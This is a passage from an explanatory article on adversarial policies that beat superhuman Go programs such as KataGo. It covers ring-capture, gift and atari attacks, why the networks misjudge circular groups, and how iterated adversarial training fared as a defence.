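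A much weaker KataGo network from early in training became harder to beat while the adversary was learning the first trick. It often played unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the large chain. A stronger network skips such moves because they normally waste a turn.

### Search as protection

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

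| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary had trained only against the patched program, but it also beat the unpatched one, so the patch did not cause the losses. By the formula 2w − 1, where w is the adversary's win rate, the unpatched program's exploitability was at least 0.95 out of 1 at 4,096 visits and at least 0.44 at ten million, ignoring sampling error.

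That error is large in the last two rows, which are based on only 50 games each. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% and from 58% to 84%, so the underlying win rate could be the same in both, although both results are clearly below 97.3%. At ten million visits, the program also ran 1,024 searches in parallel to finish its games in reasonable time, and searching in parallel tends to make each visit less useful.

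Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. A version from about halfway through training, at 7.6%, already won 94% of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits, and an earlier version, at 4.7%, won 65%.

More search improves KataGo's judgement of rings, but the adversary's lower win rate against deeper search is not enough to show this. The adversary's own search assumes a victim that doesn't look ahead, and this assumption becomes less accurate as the victim searches more. KataGo might also form fewer rings when it searches more. To test its judgement separately, the researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. When they gave KataGo more visits in those positions, it chose a winning move in 2 of the 10 with 5,000 visits, in 5 with 50,000 and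 in 8 with 500,000.

These ten games came from an older adversary that had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits. To avoid the final version's traps, KataGo had to look further ahead. When the final version beat KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 in the games with less search. The researchers also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost to the final version while using a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits for each position, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

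At ten million visits, a single move already takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Search therefore stopped the pass attack completely with almost no extra computation, but it was only a partial defence against the cyclic attack and required a great deal of computation. The most likely reason is that the pass attack ends the game one move after KataGo's mistake, whereas a ring may take eight or more moves to capture, and KataGo's network steers the search away from the lines that lead to the capture.

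### Losing to beginners

A Go novice who helped develop the attack beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The same player beat the pass adversary by 253.5 and 314.5 points, according to the team's game records in *Human games*.

The cyclic adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so the adversary's losses show that it exploits KataGo rather than playing stronger Go. If its 97.3% win rate reflected general playing strength, its Elo rating would be about 620 points above KataGo's at 4,096 visits, which is itself far above any human's. Instead, it holds a beginner's rank on the public Go server, near the bottom of the scale, based on more than 2,300 games.

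The cyclic attack also shows that a stronger player can lack a skill that weaker players have. A beginner can see that a surrounded chain is running out of liberties, but KataGo, which is far stronger in almost every other respect, failed to detect this in these positions.

The adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it either captures the ring and wins by a wide margin or loses heavily. Of the ten games against KataGo at 4,096 visits on the project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it won eight, most by more than 100 points, and lost two, by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The expert on the team examined ten games that the adversary lost and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. In four of them the adversary could have captured the ring but played elsewhere. In the other six KataGo broke through the encirclement, often with moves that it might have played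 anyway.

### Other programs and human attackers

The researchers also tested the adversary against two other programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both set to search deeply enough for superhuman play. The adversary's search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than those of its actual opponent.

These win rates are low, but a beginner should win practically no games against such programs. In an online discussion with Wu, KataGo's developer, a researcher who worked on the attack calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245, enough for the world's top 250. The adversary won these games with the same ring strategy, which shows that the other programs shared the weakness.

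Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions with rings, and all three misjudged the rings as badly as KataGo did, which suggests that they fully shared its weakness. The gap between 97.3% and 6.1% probably arose because the adversary had practised only against KataGo. It had learned how to get KataGo to build a ring, and other programs respond differently to the same moves.

A person can adapt to such differences. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine planned to set up an inner group for the program to surround, encircle the ring of stones that formed around it, and make the capture certain before the program defended. Pelrine also had to keep enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

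| Opponent | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo program and the strongest bot on the KGS Go server | Won 14 of 15 games |
| The same bot, with 3, 5 or 9 extra stones at the start | Won every game |
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 games |

In the one game Pelrine lost to JBXKata005, the capture succeeded, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Other people have since used the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

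The most striking of these results is Pelrine's win against a bot that had nine handicap stones, which are extra stones that the weaker player in Go may place before the game begins. A human professional who received nine stones would beat any opponent almost every time, so ordinary strength at Go cannot explain Pelrine's win. By move 141, he had completely encircled the bot's ring, but the encirclement had many weaknesses and the bot could easily have saved the ring. It failed to do so and resigned after move 227.

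These wins also show that the weakness did not depend on a precise arrangement of stones. If the adversary had relied on a few exact patterns that KataGo's network happens to misevaluate, a person could hardly have reproduced them in new games against different programs.

### Whether "superhuman" still fits

One participant in the same online discussion disputed that people had beaten KataGo, because a training run that used a large amount of computing power had found the strategy and people only carried it out. The participant compared this to querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times until a line that beat it turned up, and doubted that someone who then played that line against Carlsen would really have beaten him. Another participant replied that before a game against Carlsen, they would certainly study his games with a computer and play any refutation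 it found of an opening he liked.

The objection is partly right about who deserves credit for the wins, because nobody is known to have used the ring strategy against KataGo before the attack, although many strong players had studied and played the program since 2019. But "superhuman" describes the program, and a program that loses 14 of 15 games to a prepared human has a serious weakness regardless of who discovered it.

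The evidence that KataGo is superhuman comes from a chain of comparisons. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo was stronger than ELF OpenGo, and more search made KataGo stronger. From these results, Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's rating is about 4,500 at 512 playouts per move, compared with 3,845 for the best human at the time. The estimate assumes that strength is transitive, which the cyclic attack shows is not always true. It is still a reasonable guide to games against people who play ordinary Go, because the comparisons come from ordinary games.

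KataGo is therefore "superhuman" in its average results against human players, but not in the sense that no human can beat it, because people who knew the attack could do so reliably.

A match in July 2026 tested KataGo against ordinary play at the highest human level. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against it with a two-stone handicap. He lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points, as the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won the third by 11.5 points, according to the Chinese news site Guancha in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours per game plus extra time.

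The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits Shin's two-stone handicap. Yangcheng Evening News puts the value of two stones at about 17 points, and Guancha gives Shin's lead at the start of the third game as 18.5. Shin won the second and third games by smaller margins, so KataGo gained roughly 12 to 14 points on Shin during the second game and about 6 or 7 during the third. Part of this gain may be due to caution, since a player who is ahead can give up points for safety, but the scores are no evidence that Shin would have won without the extra stones.

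Shin also played quite differently from Pelrine, trying to avoid fights and protect the early lead. Shin opened the second game with Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a long, complicated sequence that fills a large part of the board and leaves less room for a comeback. Go programs used to misplay this opening, but Wu had added many of its variations to KataGo's training. Yangcheng Evening News presents Shin's choice as a way to shrink the open board, not as an attempt to exploit the old weakness.

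Shin needed two extra stones to win two games out of three, while Pelrine won after giving away nine. They played different programs, and KataGo had been training on ring positions for more than three years by the time Shin played it, so comparing the two results gives only a rough measure of how much the trick helps. Neither report of Shin's wins mentions an attempt to capture a ring. The match supports the view that KataGo is stronger than any human at ordinary Go, but it gives no evidence on whether the 2026 version can still lose to an opponent who tries to capture a ring.

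## Why KataGo misjudges circular groups

KataGo handles most fights over surrounded groups better than any human, but it makes mistakes when the surrounding stones form a ring. One explanation is that its network learned a shortcut for judging groups that works on ordinary shapes but fails on rings. Another is that this type of network has trouble with rings, and a third is that self-play produced too few rings to learn from. More than one may be right.

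### Counting liberties around a loop

Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed the most detailed version of the shortcut in a 2023 online discussion. KataGo used a convolutional network at the time. In each convolutional layer, the new numbers for a point depend only on the previous layer's numbers at that point and its eight neighbours, so information moves one point per layer and takes 18 layers to cross a 19-by-19 board. Wu compares this to the game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next.

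Under this constraint, a natural way to count the liberties of a long chain is to pass running totals from stone to stone in every direction, with each stone adding its own liberties. If a stone receives a count of 3 from the east and touches one more liberty itself, it passes a count of 4 to the west. This gives the right answer on a chain that branches like a tree, because there is only one route between any two stones. On a ring, a total can travel back to where it started, and the same liberties can be counted again because the total doesn't show which ones it already includes.

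The following illustration uses invented numbers, not measurements from KataGo. Suppose that 16 stones have two liberties between them, and each liberty touches only one stone. The stones stand either in a line or in a ring around a 3-by-3 area. This is the count that reaches a stone with no liberty of its own:

| Rounds of passing | 16 stones in a line | 16 stones in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 4 |
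| 32 | 2 | 8 |
| 48 | 2 | 12 |

Every 16 rounds, each of the ring's two liberties is counted twice, once from each direction, which adds four to the total. After 48 rounds, the chain appears to have twelve liberties and looks safe, even though the opponent could capture it in two moves.

A network could avoid this by labeling each count with its origin. Wu expects this method to be harder to learn and to use more of the network's capacity. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and because such rings occur in practically every game. Wu thought this account was more than 70% likely to be broadly right, though the details might be wrong.

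Two features of KataGo complicate the explanation. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary code already gives the network liberty counts, because Go programs used to overlook captures of very large groups. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes adding a mechanism that gathers information from the whole board within a single layer.

Neither feature rules out the hypothesis. A group's survival depends on more than its liberty count. For example, it also depends on the size of the group's eyes and on which liberties the opponent can fill without preparation. The network still has to combine such facts along the group, and a summary of the whole board would not show which of them a running total already includes. But if the hypothesis is right, the network is probably double-counting some measure of safety broader than the liberty count.

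### What happens when the ring is broken

One participant in the 2023 discussion doubted the hypothesis because KataGo solves other problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supports the hypothesis, since the errors appear when there is a large ring and not when there are only interior liberties.

Wu had tested this by editing positions. In some, a group surrounds an enemy group and links back to itself, forming a ring. In the others, the inner group is just as thoroughly surrounded, but a diagonal cut keeps the surrounding stones from closing into a ring. KataGo consistently misjudged the positions with a ring, whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the group inside. It judged the others correctly.

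Wang and colleagues made even smaller edits. In a position they built by hand, they swapped the colours of two neighbouring stones to complete or break the ring. The swap did not affect the score, the best next moves, or any group's liberties or survival, yet many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards very differently. They did the same with a position from a real game, where changing the colour of one stone moved the score by at most one point. Since almost nothing else differs within each pair, the ring must be causing most of the error.

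These edits show what triggers the error but not which calculation goes wrong. In the later interview, Wu describes a different shortcut that also fails on rings. A false eye looks like an eye, but its owner will eventually have to fill it to keep the surrounding stones connected. Players usually treat an eye as false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, the stones may stay connected around the other side, so two eyes that look false can keep the group alive. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon, and it also confuses people when they first see it.

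The false-eye rule alone cannot explain the cyclic attack. A network that mistakes real eyes for false ones would underestimate a ring, whereas KataGo loses to the attack because it overestimates one. Double-counting fits the attack better. Still, KataGo may use both shortcuts in different positions, and when Wu began adding rings to its training, the examples varied both the number of liberties and the number of eyes that only looked false.

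Most of the very large chains that the adversary captured partway through its training were not rings, so KataGo's raw network has some difficulty with large chains of any shape. Search largely corrected those errors, but KataGo still misjudged rings even with search.

### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside KataGo's network. Each layer of the network they attacked produces 256 channels, which are 19 by 19 grids of numbers called activations. The researchers ran the network without search on two versions of a position, one with a complete ring and one with the ring broken, and subtracted one set of activations from the other.

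At layer 26, two or three channels stood out, especially two that the researchers label M4 and K15. The values in these channels differed across the whole board, even though the positions differed by a single stone. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels stood out in the hand-made pair. In a third pair, where the ring was safe either way, the difference was fainter but still visible. As a control, the researchers made a similar small change to a position where the ring was already broken, and the two channels showed nothing unusual.

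In a second comparison, the researchers kept the position fixed and compared the network they had attacked with a later one that had trained on ring positions. The largest differences were again in M4 and K15, the same channels that had changed most when the ring was broken.

This is good evidence that these channels are involved in the error, but the error may begin in earlier layers. Across nine successive KataGo networks, the latest one, which had trained on rings the longest, began to differ from the others after about layer 11. The difference was clear by layer 16 and larger from about layer 21. Wang and colleagues therefore caution that layer 26 may only be where the problem shows most strongly.

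The channels might also reflect the network's conclusion rather than the faulty calculation. A channel that tracks how safe a large group is, or who is winning, would change when the ring breaks, and would change less in a position where the ring is safe, as happened here. The decisive experiment would alter M4 and K15 directly and check whether KataGo's evaluation improves. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on these channels but did not try it. They also did not find a liberty count in the activations, so the analysis is compatible with Wu's hypothesis but does not confirm it.

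### A different architecture with the same weakness

Every Go program known by 2023 to fall for the cyclic attack probably used a convolutional network. This made the architecture a plausible cause, especially given Wu's argument about passing information between neighbours. The obvious alternative was a transformer, in which every part of the board can draw information directly from every other part within a single layer. When asked whether a transformer would help, Wu said he had "no idea".

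Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program that used a 16-layer vision transformer, a type of neural network developed for images, instead of a convolutional network. Training was similar to KataGo's and took the equivalent of 563 days on one graphics processor. The program learned only from its own games, so it could not have picked up the error by imitating a convolutional program.

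The transformer was weaker than a convolutional network with the same amount of search, but it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits per move. According to *Vision transformer*, the team's page about the experiment, it won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits. It lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger opening. Wu had specially added this opening to KataGo's training, but the researchers had not added it to the transformer's.

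The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, where the transformer plays well below its best. Its win rate against ELF OpenGo was similar, at 3.5%. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits, twice as many as it needs to match the best humans.

The adversary won with a variant of the same strategy. In one typical game, it claimed the centre at move 17 and completed an inner group there by move 49. The transformer did not close its ring around that group until move 248, when the board was very crowded. It captured the inner group a few moves later, but the adversary built a new one in the same space, and by move 283 the ring could not be saved. Kellin Pelrine, the expert who had beaten KataGo programs by hand, also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits with a cyclic attack.

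Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Their experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without a convolutional network, but it does not rule out that the architecture makes some difference. They mention a hybrid of the two architectures that handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, though it was also vulnerable. That hybrid had learned from other players' games rather than from self-play, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an agent trained from scratch would do.

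The result is also consistent with the more general part of Wu's hypothesis. A transformer can move information across the board in one step, but it must still determine which stones belong together and whether they can survive, and it may learn a shortcut for that too. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards, where information travels a shorter distance, so distance alone is unlikely to be the problem. With only 16 layers, it may have had too few steps to learn a better method. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better.

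KataGo has since changed architecture. According to its training log, the first official release with transformer support came on July 29, 2026, and the new models are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. On August 25, the project added the first transformers to its main training run and began moving self-play to them. A transformer now has the run's highest reliable rating. In September, the developers reported that training problems were probably still limiting the new networks.

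Nobody appears to have published a test of KataGo's transformer networks on ring positions. A good result alone would be hard to interpret, because KataGo's training already includes rings. Comparing the transformers with the last convolutional networks would be more informative, since networks in the run learn from a shared pool of games. If the transformers did much better on kinds of ring that training had not included, the architecture would be part of the reason. Showing that they are safe from the attack would also require training a new adversary against them.

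### Too few rings, or a limit of deep learning

If convolution is not necessary for the error, the leading explanation is the way these programs learn. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an agent that plays only against itself may have little reason to explore unusual positions.

Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years, and Go commentators usually report it. The network's training games probably included some, but because a shortcut works in more than 99.9% of games, training does little to replace it with a more complicated method.

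KataGo's progress after Wu added rings to its training supports this explanation. Within two months of KataGo starting a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from such positions, its predictions had changed dramatically in many of those positions and were still improving. Posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu reported that most of the progress was in positions close to the final capture, and that the learning would take several more networks to spread back to earlier ones. This delay would be expected if the program learns from its own search, because the search can't value an early position correctly until the network can judge the positions it leads to.

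The adversary provides further evidence that more examples help. Its network is convolutional like KataGo's, and smaller, but it trained on many games that were decided by rings. It learned to judge rings well enough to steer KataGo into losing one, although Wang and colleagues suspect that it sometimes misjudges them too. So a convolutional network can learn a good deal about rings if it trains on enough of them, at least about the kinds that come up in its own games.

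It is still unclear how far that learning extends. Wu now says that KataGo correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings vary in size, eyes and liberties, and several groups sometimes fight at once, so the number of combinations is huge. People usually grasp the idea from a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of each combination. Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo networks trained on many rings still lost to new variants that humans find no harder to defend against.

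A similar pattern appeared in much weaker programs. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, trained AlphaZero-style agents for Go and for Gomoku, a game of five in a row. During training, a set of rules guided the search towards forced defensive moves, such as rescuing stones in atari. The researchers then removed the guidance to see what the network had learned. Agents trained with guidance found the defence more often than agents trained without it, by 17.3 percentage points on new examples of familiar shapes but only 1.3 points on unfamiliar shapes.

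Tseng and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies with AlphaZero-style training or with deep learning in general. Several experiments could help separate the two:

- Train a network directly on a wide range of ring positions with correct answers, without any self-play. If it still fails on new kinds of ring, self-play cannot be the whole explanation.
- Leave one kind of ring out of training, and one kind of ordinary fight with equally many examples. If the network copes equally well with both when it finally meets them, rings were simply too rare. If it fails only on rings, they are harder for it to learn.
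- Train an agent against a more varied set of opponents without adding any rings by hand. If it discovers and corrects the weakness itself, the narrowness of ordinary self-play was the main cause.

The existing evidence fits a combination of causes. The scarcity of rings explains why KataGo's faulty shortcut survived years of self-play, and it is hard to explain otherwise why KataGo improved so quickly after Wu added rings to its training. But scarcity does not explain why a network that has since seen many rings still fails on slightly different ones, when a human beginner would not. That failure suggests a limit on how these networks generalise, although rings are still such a small share of KataGo's training that the cause could be too few examples.

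## Training on known attacks as a defence

If KataGo misjudges rings because it has seen too few of them, training it on more should help. Its developers have done this since December 2022. Tseng and colleagues attacked the resulting networks and also tried a more intensive defence, in which KataGo trained against one adversary after another. Both defences worked well against fixed attacks, which come from adversaries that have finished training, but neither withstood adaptive attacks, in which an adversary trains further against the defended network.

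### Three standards of robustness

Since perfect play in Go is out of reach, Tseng and colleagues set three more modest standards.

A program is human-robust if it does not lose through blunders that a person would avoid. The researchers define this precisely by imagining an all-knowing observer who can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better, which in Go means winning instead of losing. Habits that help only by luck don't count as intentional. For example, some beginners hurry to capture stones that are already dead, which may happen to spoil a trap, but they stop once they learn that it wastes moves.

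Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an adversary that achieves a given win rate against the victim. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so a successful attack shows only that this minimum is no higher than the compute the attack used. For a 50% win rate, the minimum is at most the compute used to train the victim, because an identical copy of the victim would win half its games against it. The researchers therefore report an attack's compute as a share of the victim's training compute.

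Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program overcomes an opponent as it searches more. The benchmark is the program's progress against a copy of itself that always uses 512 visits. KataGo's website estimates that doubling a network's speed is worth about 150 to 250 Elo points. If every doubling of search were worth that much, the seven doublings from 512 to 65,536 visits would add at least 1,050 points, and the program would beat its 512-visit copy in more than 99% of games. A program that still loses about half its games to an adversary at 65,536 visits falls far short of this.

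### Starting games from ring positions

KataGo initially started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions modelled on the original cyclic attack. Go players online then found other rings of stones that it misplayed, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

This was enough to stop the original adversary. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website, reports that the May 2023 network, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against that adversary. The undefended network had lost every game. The researchers then trained the adversary against the new network for another 168 million steps. The retrained adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5%) when it used 100,000. The adversary still captured rings, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

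By December 2023, KataGo's latest network had received 3.3 times as much of this training as the May network. Tseng and colleagues trained two adversaries against it, and one found a weakness unrelated to rings.

### The gift attack

To encourage variety, the researchers started this adversary from an early version of the original one, saved before it had learned to capture rings. After training against the December 2023 network, it won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones.

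The trap is built around a group of the adversary's stones that is dead because it cannot make a second eye on its own. KataGo has one stone in the space where that eye would be. The attack then takes four moves:

1. KataGo adds a second stone next to the first, which gains nothing and leaves both in atari.
2. The adversary captures the two stones with a single move.
3. KataGo would now like to capture the stone that made the capture. This would return the whole board to its state before the gift, so the superko rule forbids it, and KataGo has to play elsewhere.
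4. The adversary completes its second eye, and the dead group is alive.

KataGo could still recapture if it first made a threat that the adversary had to answer, because the extra stones would make the board position new. The attack therefore works best when the adversary's other groups are too solid to threaten.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, describes a typical game. By move 24, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98%. From move 206, it offers the adversary two stones several times without harm. At move 263, the adversary forms an eye at the top of the board, after which any such gift there will save the adversary's group. KataGo makes one there at move 344 and another on the left side at move 366, and loses by 10.5 points.

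The mistake is odd because KataGo trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. The gift would not help KataGo even without the superko rule. Training on rings probably didn't cause the weakness, since Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the positions that this adversary creates. But the adversary could not lead the older networks into such positions, and it won no games against the undefended 2022 network, even at 4 visits.

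Search is a fairly good defence against this attack. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits, because the loss follows only a few moves after the gift. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo with a single visit but failed at 256 and 512 visits. The researchers suspect that the attack works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but does not search long enough to find what happens next.

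### A second patch and a larger ring

The other adversary was developed by training the one that had attacked the May 2023 network further, against KataGo's new networks as they came out. It won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer ring attacks that worked, so the adversary had to specialise.

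In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's fell from 91% to zero in 200 games at 512 visits.

The researchers then trained the 2023 adversary further against the May 2024 network, which produced an attack with a larger, oblong ring. The adversary won 56% of games when the network used 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against more than 1,024.

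| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Ring at the side | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
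| May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The last column includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary that training started from. The original attack appears at 10%, not the 14% that Wang and colleagues reported, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. A win rate means little without the number of visits. For instance, the paper's introduction mentions a 92% win rate for a retrained ring attack on KataGo without giving a visit count, but no ring attack on a defended KataGo network in the table exceeds 75%.

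People can also still use these attacks. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits using the fixed inner shape. He beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt using the large ring.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers could afford only a small share of training on rings, because they mainly wanted a program that plays ordinary Go well. Tseng and colleagues gave robustness a higher priority. Starting from the undefended 2022 network and the original adversary, they repeated two steps nine times:

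1. Train the victim, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest in self-play, until its win rate levels off.
2. Freeze the victim and train the adversary against it, until the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits or reaches a limit on compute.

The victim learned from only one side of its games against the adversary, so those games made up about a tenth of the data. This method needs no hand-written positions, so it could in principle work in games the researchers do not understand.

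Each victim quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. With at least 16 visits, it usually beat the earlier adversaries too, probably because its training set still included data from every previous round. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries play very badly apart from their one attack. At 4 visits, the victim remained vulnerable.

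The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. With both programs at 4,096 visits, the final victim lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it was trained from, though it was still far stronger than any human.

After the ninth defence, the researchers trained the adversary once more. It won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The introduction gives 90% for this attack, again without a visit count. The adversary places four stones in a small diamond, lets KataGo surround them, and then captures the ring.

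### Attackers from outside the loop

That adversary had trained against every version of the victim, which a real attacker might not be able to do. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against only the final version of the victim. One started from the early version without a ring strategy, and the other from the original cyclic adversary.

| Attack on the final victim | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Compute, as a share of the victim's |
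|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary from the nine rounds | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| "Atari" adversary | 81% | 4% | – | under 5% |
| "Stalling" adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The atari adversary gets its name from the many stones it leaves open to immediate capture. It exploits a shape called the bamboo joint, in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. The joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner plays on the other. The adversary induces KataGo to build a ring with several such joints, surrounds it, and then threatens to split them. KataGo defends by filling the gaps, and each move uses up one of the ring's liberties. In a game on the team's page *Iterated adversarial training*, KataGo makes its last such mistake at move 222 and loses the whole ring at move 223. It could have captured some of the adversary's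 exposed stones instead.

The stalling adversary passes during the opening and then builds a fairly conventional ring. It relies on a default setting that keeps KataGo from passing in reply. If KataGo passed as White, the game would end and it would win through komi. The researchers expect that if they had turned the setting off before training, the adversary would have found a different attack.

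Both adversaries used 600 visits against a victim with 512, but they did not need this advantage to win most of their games. With only 64 visits, these two and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of games against their victims. Without any search, the three won between 13% and 29%. They are far weaker than their victims at ordinary Go, so they must have been exploiting specific mistakes.

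A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the team's online article about the study, suggested that the gift and atari attacks exploit the network's limited horizon, because the disaster is a few moves too far ahead for it to notice. This fits the fact that both attacks succeed less often as the victim searches more. It explains the large ring and diamond attacks less completely, since they often succeed even at 65,536 visits.

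The adversary from the nine rounds won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits, so the low win rates at that level do not show that the final victim is safe. Researchers also cannot easily predict whether a weak attack will improve with more training, since the original adversary, too, began to win against deep search only late in its training.

In rounds five, six and eight of the nine, the adversaries did poorly against victims with 16 or more visits, but the final adversary beat all of those victims, even at high visit counts. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on mediocre strategies, and some had trained only briefly. A developer who stopped after round eight could have wrongly concluded that the defence was strong.

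### Whether attack or defence costs more

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), about 18 times the 282 spent training the victims. The gap was widest in round four, when the defence took 8 GPU-days and the attack took 1,195, although the researchers think they wasted 420 of the attack's GPU-days on a poor choice of practice opponents.

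Removing a known attack takes little compute by these figures, but a developer who defends a program this way needs compute for both attack and defence, because the victim can train only against attacks that someone has found. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and can build on earlier ones. The adversary with the large ring took 293 GPU-days beyond its predecessor, or 0.7% of the 41,511 that went into the May 2024 network.

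*Beyond the Board* reports that the defences increased the compute needed for an attack, and the totals support this. The large-ring adversary took 3,671 GPU-days including its predecessors, compared with 2,223 for the original, and it won less often at 4,096 visits. But KataGo's own training compute had almost doubled, so the attack's compute fell slightly as a percentage of KataGo's, from 10% to 9%. Against a victim with little search, the defence may not have increased the compute needed at all. The atari adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, which is less compute than the original adversary needed to learn to beat the undefended network.

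The defence helped most clearly when the program searched deeply. The undefended network lost 72% of its games at ten million visits, while the defended network, after all nine rounds of training, lost 42% with about 150 times less search. A defended program on powerful hardware is therefore much better protected than before, but losing 42% of games to an opponent that plays terrible Go is still a serious problem.

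### Learning about rings or about particular attacks

Tseng and colleagues see some hope in this defence because KataGo needed little training to learn to beat each fixed attack. If the number of useful variants is limited, training against enough of them might eventually leave an attacker with nothing to exploit. The narrow shape that the adversary relied on in late 2023 fits this idea, since it may have been one of the few that still worked.

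The variants are the main evidence against this defence. Every adversary in the nine rounds captured a ring, but the rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them. Some adversaries let KataGo surround a large group, while others staked out territory for KataGo to invade. A person who knows how to stop one of these attacks can stop nearly all of them, usually by capturing the inner group before the ring runs out of liberties, but KataGo had to learn each variant almost from the beginning. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could stop the attacks virtually every time, so none of the defended programs is human-robust.

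Two different defences, training on hand-written positions and training in games against live adversaries, also apparently left programs vulnerable to some of the same rings. The final adversary of the nine rounds had never trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, yet it won 66% of games against that network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096.

A shortage of examples is now a weaker explanation, since about a tenth of the data in the nine rounds came from games against ring adversaries. But the experiment does not rule it out, because the victim trained for only about 2% as many extra steps as KataGo had already taken. All the adversaries also descended from a single ancestor, so their attacks may have been much less varied than the full range of possible attacks. Longer training against many unrelated adversaries would test the explanation better.

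Such a test is difficult because finding attacks takes a lot of compute, and Tseng and colleagues call for more efficient ways to find them. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recommends MADRID, which searched for positions a football agent misplays, as a fast alternative, but in Go it would have to find positions that can arise in real games. Tseng and colleagues also suggest methods that help a network generalise from a few attacks, victims that keep learning while under attack, and training against populations of opponents.

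### Attacks and defences in later work

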